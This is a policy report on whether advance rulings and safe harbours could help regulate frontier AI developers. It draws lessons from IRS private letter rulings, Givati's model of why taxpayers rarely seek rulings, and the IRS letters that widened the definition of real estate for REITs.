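# Advance rulings and safe harbours as tools for frontier AI oversight

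## What advance rulings and safe harbours are, and why they are proposed for AI

In an advance ruling, an authority tells a firm in writing, before the firm acts, how the law applies to the facts the firm has stated. A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct from liability or penalty if the conduct meets stated conditions, and a firm can use one without asking for approval. US tax and securities regulators have long experience with both. More recently, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed versions of them for the developers of the most capable AI models, because a developer knows more than any regulator about what its models can do, and the law on what it must do about them is new and vague.

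### Frontier models and what their developers know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most set a threshold for the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute (reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the think tank CSIS, cites outside estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two.

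*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concluded that computing power works best as an easy first filter, because it predicts risk poorly and doesn't account for how people come to use a model.

Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Examples in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of AI companies' published policies, include helping to develop biological weapons, aiding cyberattacks, and replicating without human help. Many such capabilities also have good uses. Finding software vulnerabilities, for example, can help defenders repair software as well as help attackers break in. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities across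 major operating systems on its own.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability or is getting close to one. Testers might give the model practical problems that someone trying to make a weapon would have to solve, then compare its answers with those of specialists. Under the policies in METR's survey, a developer whose model approaches a threshold must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more tightly and add safeguards to the released product.

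Evaluation results are hard to use in an advance ruling. A company can describe a planned merger before it happens, but a developer can't include a model's test results in a request filed before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. The results also depend on how hard the testers tried, so a reassuring result can come from a short test as well as from a safe model. Bommasani and colleagues point to the time and depth of access that outside testers get, and to whether the developer pays them.

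Usually the developer runs the tests, keeps the results and decides who sees them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, states in a model liability bill that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to evaluation results, training data, design choices and control mechanisms. This is an advocate's wording, but the measurements that Bommasani and colleagues cite are consistent with it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for what happens once a model is in use.

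The gap is only partial, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, has agreements with five developers to examine models before release. Developers also lack some of the relevant information themselves, and a promise of protection cannot get them to disclose results from tests they have not run. CSIS quotes a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

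### An unsettled law

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed a similar act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the developer chooses itself. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the enacted text is no more specific on this point.

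The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a material part in a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. But it doesn't specify an evaluation score at which a risk becomes foreseeable and material, so a developer with a worrying test result has to decide for itself whether the risk meets the definition. European law has the same problem. CSIS calls the AI Act's four additional duties for frontier developers "broadly worded", and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail.

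Federal law is even less settled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By October, Democrats had made two more proposals, one to make suing developers easier and the other to create a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

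Officials have meanwhile acted without a statute of this kind. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer can read every published rule and still not know whether it may release its model, so getting an authority's answer in advance would be very useful.

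### Four ways of giving a firm certainty

The standard American example of an advance ruling is the private letter ruling. A company planning a reorganisation can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how the plan will affect its shareholders' taxes. Under the procedure in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), the company must give a complete statement of the facts, including its business reasons, and attach the relevant contracts. The IRS then applies the law to those facts, and no other taxpayer may cite the ruling as precedent.

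A no-action letter is a weaker promise, in which an agency's staff say that, on the facts described, they will not recommend enforcement. A firm unsure whether a new financial product would break federal securities law can request one from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The letter gives only the staff's position and does not bind the Commission, which decides on enforcement.

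SB 53 contains a small safe harbour. The statute prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer makes its statement without filing a request first, and argues that the exemption applies if someone later challenges the statement.

Deemed compliance means treating a firm as obeying one law because it follows another law, code or agreement. California's SB 53 has such a clause for reporting serious safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. The federal standard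 need not require reports to California, so the state could treat a developer as compliant without ever receiving its incident reports.

The table compares the four, using SB 53 for both the safe harbour and deemed compliance.

| | Private letter ruling | No-action letter | Safe harbour | Deemed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the facts | The taxpayer, under penalties of perjury | The requester | Nobody in advance; the developer judges its own case | The developer, which declares only that it will follow the federal standard |
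| Who checks them | An IRS field office, when it examines the tax return | Staff analyse the facts as described; the SEC's definition includes no separate check | An enforcer or court, if a dispute arises | State enforcers, who can treat a breach of the federal standard as a breach of SB 53 |
| Whom the answer binds | The IRS, within limits, towards that taxpayer | Nobody formally; the staff state their position towards the requester, and sometimes let others with similar facts rely on it | Enforcers and courts, towards anyone who meets the conditions | The state, towards any developer that has declared and complies |
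| Whether it is public | Yes, after deletions | Yes, in a compilation on the SEC's website | The rule is public; a developer's reliance on it may never come to light | The designation is public; the declaration goes to the state office |
| When it lapses | When the law changes or the IRS revokes it | When the staff change their position | When the conduct falls outside the conditions or legislators change them | When the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation |

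None of the four requires anyone to verify the facts before the firm gets its protection. The IRS relies instead on a later check and the threat of revocation. When a field office examines the return, it must determine whether the taxpayer described the controlling facts accurately and carried out the transaction substantially as proposed. If the taxpayer misstated or left out a controlling fact, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively. If the IRS has only changed its mind, it generally does not apply the change retroactively to a taxpayer who relied in good faith on a ruling about a proposed transaction.

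That threat works fairly well for tax, because the government can collect the money later. It would work less well for a frontier model, because once the weights are public or somebody has used the model to cause a disaster, revoking the developer's ruling cannot undo that.

### Developers and researchers

"Safe harbour" has two meanings in AI policy. The better-known one is a proposal to protect outside researchers who test models. The Federation of American Scientists notes that leading companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for "a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation", similar to the protection that many software companies already give people who look for security holes in their products.

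A safe harbour for developers protects the company that built the model. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for firms that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for large-scale harm if they meet conditions that include publishing safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

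Other groups reject the idea. ARI holds that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework that would make CAISI testing mandatory, treated liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

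In the California report of 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour for researchers and added a footnote distinguishing it from protection for developers. They also observed that incident reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives. They suggested that a developer that tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting, but they did not propose shielding developers from liability.

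### Three questions about any such bargain

Under tax and securities law, firms have long supplied facts in return for protection. The lessons for AI depend on whether those firms were candid, how they framed their requests, and whether the rule weakened over time.

Candour is how fully a firm tells the authority the facts that matter, including those that count against it. The IRS requires a complete statement of facts, but it only encourages taxpayers to volunteer legal authorities that contradict their position. In a complex case, the IRS can specifically request those legal authorities and refuse to rule if the taxpayer ignores the request.

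Strategic framing means choosing the question, facts and timing of a request to make a favourable answer likely. The IRS limits this by refusing to rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, and it ordinarily declines to rule on only part of an integrated transaction. But before ruling against a taxpayer, the IRS tells them and offers a chance to withdraw the request.

Precedent erosion is the gradual loosening of a rule as each favourable ruling becomes the starting point for the next request. It can happen even with private letter rulings, which each protect only one taxpayer, because their text is open to public inspection and tax lawyers can see which facts persuaded the IRS. No-action letters allow it more directly, since SEC staff sometimes let other firms with substantially similar facts rely on a letter.

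Supporters of the AI proposals hope that firms will disclose in exchange for legal certainty. A developer that expects a lawsuit or a blocked release has a reason to withhold a bad test result, and a promise of lighter treatment weakens that reason. The usual model is aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, and limited immunity from enforcement encourages people to file them.

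Developers might disclose only what helps them win approval. A developer could ask a narrow question and submit the evaluations its model passed, without mentioning those it never ran. The regulator would then mistake selective evidence for a full account, and the developer would have an official answer to cite in court if something went wrong.

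## Why most taxpayers do not ask for a ruling

Few American taxpayers request advance rulings, though tax scholars and practitioners commonly describe them as indispensable. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 1,436 private letter rulings in 2007. Disagreement about what taxpayers owed was far more common, as they filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals inside the IRS that year. Givati argues that few request rulings because a taxpayer with a doubtful position usually does better by not asking.

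### What a request involves

Suppose a company wants to spin off a subsidiary by giving the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, and wants to be sure that nobody will owe tax as a result. Under Revenue Procedure 2026-1, the IRS rulebook for ruling requests, it can ask for a preliminary meeting. To get one, the company must identify itself and generally must supply a draft request or a similar written explanation. If it then decides not to apply, the IRS lawyers may send their views on the issue to the officials who examine the company's tax returns, so even a preliminary meeting can draw attention to a weak position.

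The formal request must contain the facts, the documents and an analysis of how the material facts bear on the question. The company must also disclose whether it or a related party has asked about the same or a similar issue before, including in any request it withdrew, which makes it harder to withdraw a request that is going badly and try again unnoticed. A company officer with personal knowledge of the facts must then declare, under penalties of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are "true, correct, and complete". The company's lawyer can't sign for it. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average. The standard fee is $43,700, reduced to $9,775 for applicants with gross income under $10 million and $3,450 for those under $400,000.

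An IRS representative contacts the company within 21 days after the request reaches the right branch and, where possible, says what they will recommend. If the answer does not look fully favourable, the representative says whether minor changes to the transaction would fix that. The company may submit its own summary of the facts it considers controlling, and if the IRS accepts the summary, it bases the ruling on it. Near the end, the IRS may ask the company to draft the ruling. The IRS keeps the right to use a fuller statement of the facts, but the applicant has a lot of influence over the wording.

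The company has a right to one conference, normally with someone who has authority to sign the ruling. Nobody may record the conference, and the company has no right to appeal to a more senior official. The IRS then tells the company its conclusion orally. If the conclusion is adverse, the IRS issues the ruling unless the company withdraws its request within ten days.

According to Givati, companies that expect an adverse ruling commonly withdraw their requests. From 2002 to 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests and published an average of 1,332 rulings a year. IRS staff told him that the other 320 requests a year, nearly one in five, were withdrawn. The published rulings therefore lean towards approvals, which matters when other taxpayers read them for guidance, as they did with rulings on property trusts.

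If a company withdraws its request, the IRS keeps the papers and generally sends a memorandum, sometimes with its views on the issue, to the officials who examine the company's returns. Under its rules, the IRS generally skips the memorandum if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if its lawyers had not yet formed an adverse opinion. A company that learns at the conference that the IRS is leaning against it, and goes ahead with the transaction anyway, should expect the examiner to know about the issue.

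If the ruling is favourable, the company attaches it to its tax return. The ruling protects the company only if the facts it gave the IRS were complete and accurate, and the IRS also revokes a ruling retroactively if those facts change during a continuing series of transactions. A company that wants firmer protection can request a closing agreement, which is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact.

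The IRS will not rule on some subjects. Its 2026 list of domestic subjects has more than 80 entries, many of them questions of fact, such as whether an employee's pay is reasonable, whether a transfer is a gift, or whether a company made an acquisition to avoid tax. For the spin-off, the IRS will not say whether the transaction serves a business purpose, unless the company raises a point of law about that requirement. So even a successful applicant may remain uncertain about something important. The IRS can also decline a request because it lacks the staff. It keeps a separate list for international questions, which it updated in January 2026, as Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Rev. Proc* (2026) reported.

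### How many taxpayers ask

Givati searched a legal database for every published ruling from 1980 to 2007. The annual count fell 75%, from 5,782 in 1981 to 1,436 in 2007.

The IRS's *Chief Counsel* summary for the 2025 fiscal year does not count letter rulings separately. It reports that the agency's lawyers closed 47,575 cases, of which 10.0%, or about 4,760, were guidance and assistance. That category includes published guidance, "advanced case resolution", treaties, legislation, correspondence and training, among other things. Assuming that letter rulings belong in it, there were fewer of them than in 1981, even if every case in the category was a ruling.

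The IRS's paperwork estimate in the 2026 rulebook, 3,956 respondents, is another rough guide. It is a planning figure and includes people who seek simpler determination letters from other parts of the agency, so it doesn't show that rulings have recovered since 2007. Either number is tiny beside the 271.4 million returns and other documents that the agency processed in fiscal 2025, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026), though most of those returns raise no doubtful question. The 21,588 Tax Court cases that IRS lawyers received that year are a fairer comparison, because each involved a taxpayer who disputed a bill.

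### Givati's reasons for silence

The main reason most taxpayers do not ask for a ruling is that a request guarantees inspection by the IRS, which would otherwise probably never look. In 2007, the IRS audited 1.03% of individual returns and 1.24% of corporate returns.

The biggest companies can't expect to avoid an audit. In 2004 the IRS audited all large corporations in several industries, including heavy manufacturing and retail, and 84% of those in communications, technology and media. But Givati points out that an auditor will miss some of the doubtful issues in an enormous return. A company that requests a ruling identifies and explains an issue that the auditor might have missed.

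Givati sees a reason not to ask for a ruling even when a company expects an audit and knows the auditor will spot the issue. The lawyers who write rulings work in the national office and know more than the examiners in the field, who therefore make more mistakes. A taxpayer keeps the benefit of any mistake in its favour and can appeal a mistake against it, so it should prefer to deal with the examiners. This seems right, although appeals cost money and don't always succeed.

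Publication gives the IRS a reason to be stricter in rulings than in audits. The IRS began releasing its rulings in 1977, after losing two freedom of information cases. They may not be cited as precedent, but courts sometimes quote them, and the IRS has a duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. Hardly anyone finds out if an auditor accepts a generous reading of the law, but if the national office accepts the same reading in a ruling, other taxpayers will want it too.

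Givati's remaining reason concerns commitment. Suppose, for example, that a plan would earn a company $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would choose the higher figure with probability 0.8. If the company goes to court, it can expect to pay $68,000 and keep $32,000. A different plan would leave it $40,000 after tax.

If the company asks first and the IRS rules for the higher tax, the company switches to its other plan, which would leave it $40,000. Going ahead and contesting the tax in court would leave it $32,000 on average. If the company has already gone ahead when an auditor demands $80,000, it can no longer switch, so it goes to court, because paying would leave it only $20,000. The IRS may want to avoid court, since a loss would set a precedent, so an auditor might concede a point that the ruling office would have refused.

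Givati also gives two reasons to ask for a ruling. One is that a taxpayer with a ruling avoids penalties. He thinks this benefit is small, because a taxpayer who adopts an arguable reading of unclear law rarely faces a penalty anyway. Criminal tax evasion requires a deliberate breach of a known duty. The civil fraud penalty, 75% of the underpaid tax, requires an intent to evade. The ordinary 20% penalty often doesn't apply to a position with a reasonable basis, even one with well under a 50% chance of success, and relying on professional advice is often a defence.

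The other reason is that an applicant can implicitly threaten to drop its plan if the IRS refuses. If the company in the example would pay less than $20,000 in tax on its alternative plan, the IRS would lose money by refusing, and so has a reason to approve. Being able to drop the plan helps the company here, though it hurt the company in the court example.

Several of these arguments assume that the IRS cares about revenue when it interprets the law. As evidence, Givati notes that the agency advertises its enforcement totals each year and that many employees believe supervisors reward them for bringing in extra tax, although federal law prohibits such rewards. This evidence is mostly about auditors. The lawyers who write rulings may have different incentives, which weakens the arguments about precedent, commitment and threats. His arguments about inspection and detection don't depend on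 the assumption.

### When asking pays

The chance of detection strongly affects whether a firm benefits from asking for a ruling. Suppose a doubtful tax position is worth L = 100 to a firm, and an authority that examines it will reject it with probability a = 0.6. If the firm asks, its expected loss is 0.6 × 100, or 60. If it stays silent, it loses the 100 only if the authority both finds the issue and rejects the position. With a detection probability of d = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100, or 3.

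Three further quantities can narrow the gap:

- P is the penalty for concealment, which a silent firm pays if the authority finds the issue and rejects the position.
- U is the value of certainty, such as being able to sign contracts without worrying about a tax bill.
- S is the value of the legal protection that comes with a favourable answer.

U and S are averages over all the answers the firm might get, net of the cost of applying. The expected cost of asking is then aL − U − S, and the expected cost of silence is da(L + P). Asking is cheaper when

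U + S > a[L(1 − d) − dP].

With no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 95 = 57, so certainty and protection together must be worth more than 57, which is over half the disputed amount. If they are worth nothing, the penalty alone must make asking worthwhile, so P must exceed L(1 − d)/d. At d = 0.05 that is 19 times L, or 1,900. This threshold does not depend on the probability of rejection, so the penalty has to be just as large whether the position is weak or strong.

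Real tax penalties are nowhere near this size. A 20% penalty lowers the required benefit from 57 to 56.4, and even the 75% fraud penalty lowers it only to about 54.8. Increasing the chance of detection does far more:

| Chance of detection if silent | Benefit (U + S) needed with no penalty | Benefit needed with a penalty of 20 | Penalty needed if U and S are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 56.4 | 1,900 |
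| 50% | 30 | 24 | 100 |
| 84% | 9.6 | None | About 19 |
| 100% | 0 | None | 0 |

The 84% row uses the 2004 audit rate for large technology and media companies as the chance of detection, which is too high because audits do not always find the issue. The formula is not specific to tax, so L could also be the revenue an AI developer would lose if it reported a bad test result.

The formula also uses the same probability of rejection for both routes, whereas Givati's points about expertise, precedent and commitment all suggest that the ruling office will refuse more often than an auditor. If auditors would reject the position with probability 0.4 rather than 0.6, a firm that the IRS will probably never audit would see its expected loss from not asking fall only from 3 to 2. The difference matters much more to a firm certain of detection, whose expected loss would be 40 if it did not ask and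 60 if it did.

So far the example has assumed that a refusal costs the firm the full 100. Often it won't, because a firm that asks in advance hasn't acted yet and can do something else. Let K be what the firm loses by switching to its next-best plan. After a refusal it will accept the smaller of L and K, so the condition becomes

U + S > a[min(L, K) − d(L + P)].

If K is 20 and there is no penalty, asking costs 12 on average and staying silent still costs 3, so the benefits of asking need to exceed 9 instead of 57. If K is below 5, asking costs less than staying silent even if certainty and protection are worth nothing. A firm that stays silent cannot limit its loss this way, because it has already completed the transaction by the time an auditor finds the problem.

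This fits the cases where taxpayers do ask. If a spin-off fails to qualify for tax-free treatment, the company owes tax on its gain, the shareholders owe tax on a dividend, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Certainty is very valuable to the company, which can still call off the deal before it closes. Givati says companies will seek a ruling before these transactions. He counted 123 rulings in 2007 on tax-free spin-offs and on transactions by private foundations, where managers can be taxed personally. The IRS normally refuses "comfort" rulings on questions that published law already answers, but it accommodates this demand by making an exception for spin-offs and other corporate reorganisations.

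The 123 rulings are under a tenth of that year's total, though, and some of the others did not involve a choice between asking and staying silent. A taxpayer who misses the deadline for certain tax elections needs a letter ruling to get an extension, so staying silent would gain them nothing. The IRS charges a separate fee of $14,500 for such requests. The year's total therefore probably overstates how many people volunteer a doubtful position.

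### Other explanations for the decline

Givati explains well why the number of rulings is low, but less well why it fell, because most of his reasons apply equally to 1981 and 2007. The IRS was already publishing its rulings before the 1981 peak. The corporate audit rate did fall from 2.62% in 1997 to 1.24% in 2007, but this barely changes the formula's result. If auditors found every issue they looked at, the benefit needed would rise from 58.4 to 59.3. Besides, the number of rulings was roughly constant from 1993 to 2006.

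Givati argues that higher fees do not fully explain the decline in rulings. The IRS charged nothing until 1987 and no more than $600 until 1990, yet it issued only 3,920 rulings in 1989. About two-fifths of the decline had happened by then. He adds that the fee rose from $3,966 in 1990 to $10,000 in 2007, in 2007 dollars, while the number of rulings stayed flat for most of that period.

His figures suggest that fees may have mattered more than he allows. The count dropped steeply from 1989 until it levelled off in 1993, and in the middle of that drop the IRS raised the fee from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. The timing doesn't prove that the increase caused the drop, and people with lower incomes paid only $500. But the increase fits the drop at least as well as anything in the strategic account does.

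Today's fee of $43,700 is more than four times the 2007 fee in cash terms, a much larger increase than inflation explains. Whether it deters anyone depends on the sum at stake. In the example, not asking for a ruling saves 57% of the disputed amount on average. If $1 million is in dispute, that is $570,000, far more than the fee. The fee exceeds the average saving only when less than about $77,000 is in dispute, and many taxpayers with positions that small would qualify for a reduced rate.

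More published guidance could also reduce requests, since a taxpayer who can look up the answer doesn't need to pay for a ruling. The ban on most comfort rulings has the same effect, because the IRS normally won't rule on a question that its published guidance clearly settles. The IRS has also replaced some rulings with simpler procedures. Under a 2013 procedure, a small company that makes certain elections late can often get relief without a ruling or a fee. That change came too late to affect Givati's series, but it shows that a falling count can reflect an improvement for taxpayers. Givati did not measure how much guidance the IRS published each year, so we can't tell from his data how much of the earlier decline came from published guidance.

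The IRS also keeps no-rule lists of subjects on which it won't issue rulings. The current list includes tax credits for clean electricity and semiconductor factories, so the IRS evidently adds subjects as Congress passes new laws. One year's list can't show how fast the list grew between 1981 and 2007, but it does weaken Givati's comparison between rulings and disputes. He treats the tens of thousands of court cases and appeals as a sign of how many taxpayers might have wanted a ruling. But many tax disputes are about facts, such as whether somebody's pay was reasonable, and the taxpayer could not have got a ruling on such a question. Givati accepts that some disputes are mainly factual but replies that nearly all involve some legal ambiguity. That may be true, but his definition of ambiguity includes uncertainty about what evidence will prove a fact, and the IRS often refuses to rule on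 that kind of question.

### Advance pricing agreements

Givati made a prediction that further tests his theory. When two companies in the same group trade across a border, the group can set the price so that the profit appears in the country with the lower tax rate. Tax authorities therefore require the price that independent companies would have agreed, but often no comparable sale exists. In an advance pricing agreement, a company and the IRS agree on a method for calculating these prices. For several years, the IRS cannot challenge the company's prices as long as it follows the agreement.

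The IRS introduced advance pricing agreements in 1991, and many practitioners declared them a success, but Givati was unimpressed. Companies filed 58 applications in 1995, and although the number was rising when he wrote, his chart shows it staying below about 120 a year up to 2007. For comparison, the 7,500 largest US-controlled foreign corporations had receipts of $2.3 trillion in 2002. He predicted that applications would not grow significantly even if the IRS shortened the median wait, which was 28 months in 2006.

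He reasoned that a company applying for an agreement invites the same scrutiny as one applying for a ruling. It has to open its business to specialists, who may notice other problems. The IRS imposed penalties in only 12% of the audits that led to an adjustment, so a company had little reason to fear them. A multinational can also rarely threaten to switch to an activity that would produce less tax. One of the earlier deterrents does not apply, because Congress made the agreements confidential in 1999 and the IRS need not worry that a generous one will become a precedent.

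The formula gives some reason to doubt the prediction. Large multinationals expect audits. In a survey that Givati cites, many thought the IRS was fairly or very likely to inspect their pricing within two years. Certainty is also worth more to them than to most taxpayers, because two countries may tax the same profit if they disagree about the price. When d is high and U is large, asking can be worthwhile. That could explain why applications were rising while the number of letter rulings stayed flat.

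The IRS still runs the programme but charges more for it. A new agreement costs $121,600, up from $50,000 when Givati wrote, and a renewal costs $65,900. The fee for a small case has risen from $22,500 to $57,500. These fees are trivial compared with the amounts in the largest disputes, such as the one GlaxoSmithKline settled for $3.4 billion in 2006, but they could put off a smaller corporate group. The fees alone don't show whether Givati was right about the number of applications. Agreements were rare up to 2007, as he claimed, but his prediction that they would stay rare went against the trend in his own chart and the incentives of the companies most likely to face an audit.

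## How private rulings widened the definition of real estate

Few taxpayers receive private letter rulings, but many more people read them. From 2007 onwards, the IRS told a series of companies, in letters each meant for a single taxpayer, that their power lines, phone towers, cables or steel storage racks were real estate. This helped companies that few people would call landlords avoid corporate tax on most of their profits. The letters are public, so outsiders can compare each one with the law the IRS was supposed to apply.

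### What a REIT is

Congress created the real estate investment trust (REIT) in 1960 so that small investors could own a share of large, professionally managed properties. An ordinary corporation pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay again on their dividends. A REIT can deduct the dividends it pays, so only the shareholders pay tax on the profit it distributes. At the 35% federal rate of the early 2010s, a corporation with $100 million of taxable profit owed $35 million, while a REIT that earned the same profit and distributed all of it owed nothing.

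A REIT has to pass several tests in return. At least 75% of its assets must be real estate, cash or government securities at the end of each quarter. At least 75% of its gross income must come from property-related sources such as "rents from real property", and at least 95% from a wider group of passive sources that includes those rents. A REIT generally can't run an active business itself, but it can own a subsidiary that does so and pays ordinary corporate tax.

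Whether a company can be a REIT can therefore depend on how the IRS classifies one type of asset. Suppose a storage company has $50 million of buildings, $30 million of steel racks and $20 million of vehicles and equipment. If the racks are real property, 80% of its assets qualify. If they aren't, only 50% do, and the company can't be a REIT.

The IRS's 1962 definition of real property covered land, buildings and other "inherently permanent structures", including components such as wiring and lifts. It excluded "assets accessory to the operation of a business", such as machinery and grocery counters. Between 1969 and 1975 the IRS applied this definition in published revenue rulings, which other taxpayers may cite. It accepted railway tracks as real property, along with mobile homes strapped to foundations in a planned community. In a 1975 ruling on a microwave network, it accepted the towers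 but excluded the antennae, the racks of equipment bolted to the floor and ceiling, and the waveguides (metal pipes that carried the signal to the antennae).

The IRS then published nothing on new types of asset for almost forty years, according to the law firm Proskauer's *New Proposed Regulations Provide Welcome Guidance on the Definition of Real Property*. Companies with newer assets asked for private rulings instead.

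### Towers, billboards, data centres and cables

*REITs and the Expanding Universe of "Rents from Real Property"* (Keator, 2013) describes the early letters on infrastructure. In 2007 the IRS approved what was apparently an electricity transmission system as real estate, because the system could not feasibly be moved and was a "passive conduit" for power generated elsewhere. The IRS used the same reasoning for gas pipelines in 2009. It also approved a storage terminal in 2010 and an offshore oil platform in 2012, but not the platform's machinery.

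In April 2011 the IRS (2011) ruled that a company's communications towers were real estate. This was a small step, because the company had told the IRS that its towers generally met the same construction standards as those in the 1975 ruling. The letter went further by also treating some intangible assets as real estate. When the company bought other tower businesses, accounting rules required it to record some of the price as goodwill and customer relationships. The IRS reasoned that because the company held only real property, these assets must derive from it and were therefore real estate too.

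The tax code already lets owners elect to treat outdoor advertising displays as real property, so the IRS instead had to decide whether an advertiser who buys a slot on a rotating digital billboard is paying rent. It ruled in two 2014 letters that the payments were rent.

Data-centre buildings were undoubtedly real estate, but companies wanted to know how the specialised systems and services inside would be treated. According to the law firm Sutherland, the IRS ruled in June 2014 that income from certain services could count as rent, including connecting tenants' equipment and some "remote hands" work, in which the landlord's staff carry out tasks for tenants. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201537020* records that the IRS approved a data-centre company's buildings, integrated components and property-related intangibles the following year.

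In August, the IRS (2014) ruled that a company's fibre-optic cables counted as real estate. The cables were part of small cellular systems that the company leased to phone carriers, installed in places such as stadiums and along streets. The company asked only about the cables and the pipes around them, and said it would treat the antennae, signal converters and cabinets as personal property. The IRS likened the cables to railway tracks because both are passive conduits.

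The company's choice of question was sensible and open, since the 1975 ruling had already excluded antennae. But that ruling had also excluded waveguides, which, like coaxial cable, carried signals without generating them. The IRS mentioned the waveguide exclusion in its 2014 analysis but didn't explain why coaxial cable inside a building was different. It could have pointed to the 1962 definition, which included a building's wiring, since the company's cables ran through the walls in much the same way.

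### Storage racks and the 2013 pause

Iron Mountain, which stores documents in warehouses, announced in June 2012 that it planned to become a REIT. It needed the IRS to agree that its steel racks were real estate. A year later it disclosed that the IRS was "tentatively adverse". The law firm Skadden (2013) wrote that the IRS had historically compared some racks to supermarket counters secured to the floor, which did not qualify as real estate.

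Around the same time, the IRS formed an internal working group to study how it defined real estate, and paused rulings on the subject. Data Center Knowledge's *IRS Review Puts REIT Conversions on Hold* (2013) reported that shares in Iron Mountain and the data-centre company Equinix fell on the news. The pause also affected the billboard company Lamar. An article on the legal site JD Supra noted that the IRS had already approved the kinds of asset that Equinix and Lamar owned, so companies worried that it was changing its position. Another JD Supra article said the IRS was checking whether its recent letters agreed with the 1962 definition and the early published rulings.

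On 14 November 2013 the IRS told companies that it would start issuing rulings again. Gonzalez, Polster and colleagues (2013) noted in *IRS Completes Review of REIT Ruling Standards and Resumes Issuing Rulings* that the IRS had not published the working group's conclusions. Iron Mountain warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that it did not know whether the IRS had changed its standards.

In June 2014 Iron Mountain (2014) announced that the IRS had accepted its racks as real estate. In January 2015 the IRS released a letter on steel racks, dated 9 July 2014, with the taxpayer's name removed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) thought the taxpayer was likely Iron Mountain.

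The company in that letter told the IRS (2015) that engineers or architects designed each rack for a specific building. The racks had several levels, each up to 24 feet high, and most had built-in lighting, smoke detection and fire suppression. Each needed a building permit, and the company had never reused one elsewhere. When it left a leased building, it took out the racks and sold them for scrap. The IRS treated the lack of reuse as evidence of permanence, although removing a structure when the tenant leaves could also suggest that it is temporary.

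The IRS concluded that the racks were comparable to the mobile homes and microwave towers in its old rulings. It described the 1975 exclusion of bolted equipment racks but did not say why the new racks were different. Their size and custom design may be the reason. Alston & Bird thought the reliance on old rulings made the decision "seem easier than it was".

The company had depreciated most of its racks as personal property, which gave it faster tax deductions. It disclosed this to the IRS, switched to slower depreciation and added the difference to its taxable income over four years. The IRS had observed that taxpayers usually want a broad definition of real property for REITs and a narrow one for depreciation.

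### How advisers used the letters

Section 6110(k)(3) of the tax code bars citing private letter rulings as precedent, so another company with identical racks can't hold the IRS to its answer. But lawyers can still study a letter to predict what the IRS will do, or arrange a client's affairs to match the letter.

In a 2013 article, Keator listed five features that the approved infrastructure generally shared. For example, it was passive and practically immovable, and the owner leased it to a licensed operator who paid all the expenses. He advised practitioners to check for these features before requesting a ruling or writing an opinion on similar assets. A lawyer's opinion gives a client some comfort without involving the IRS, so a private ruling can influence companies that never ask for one.

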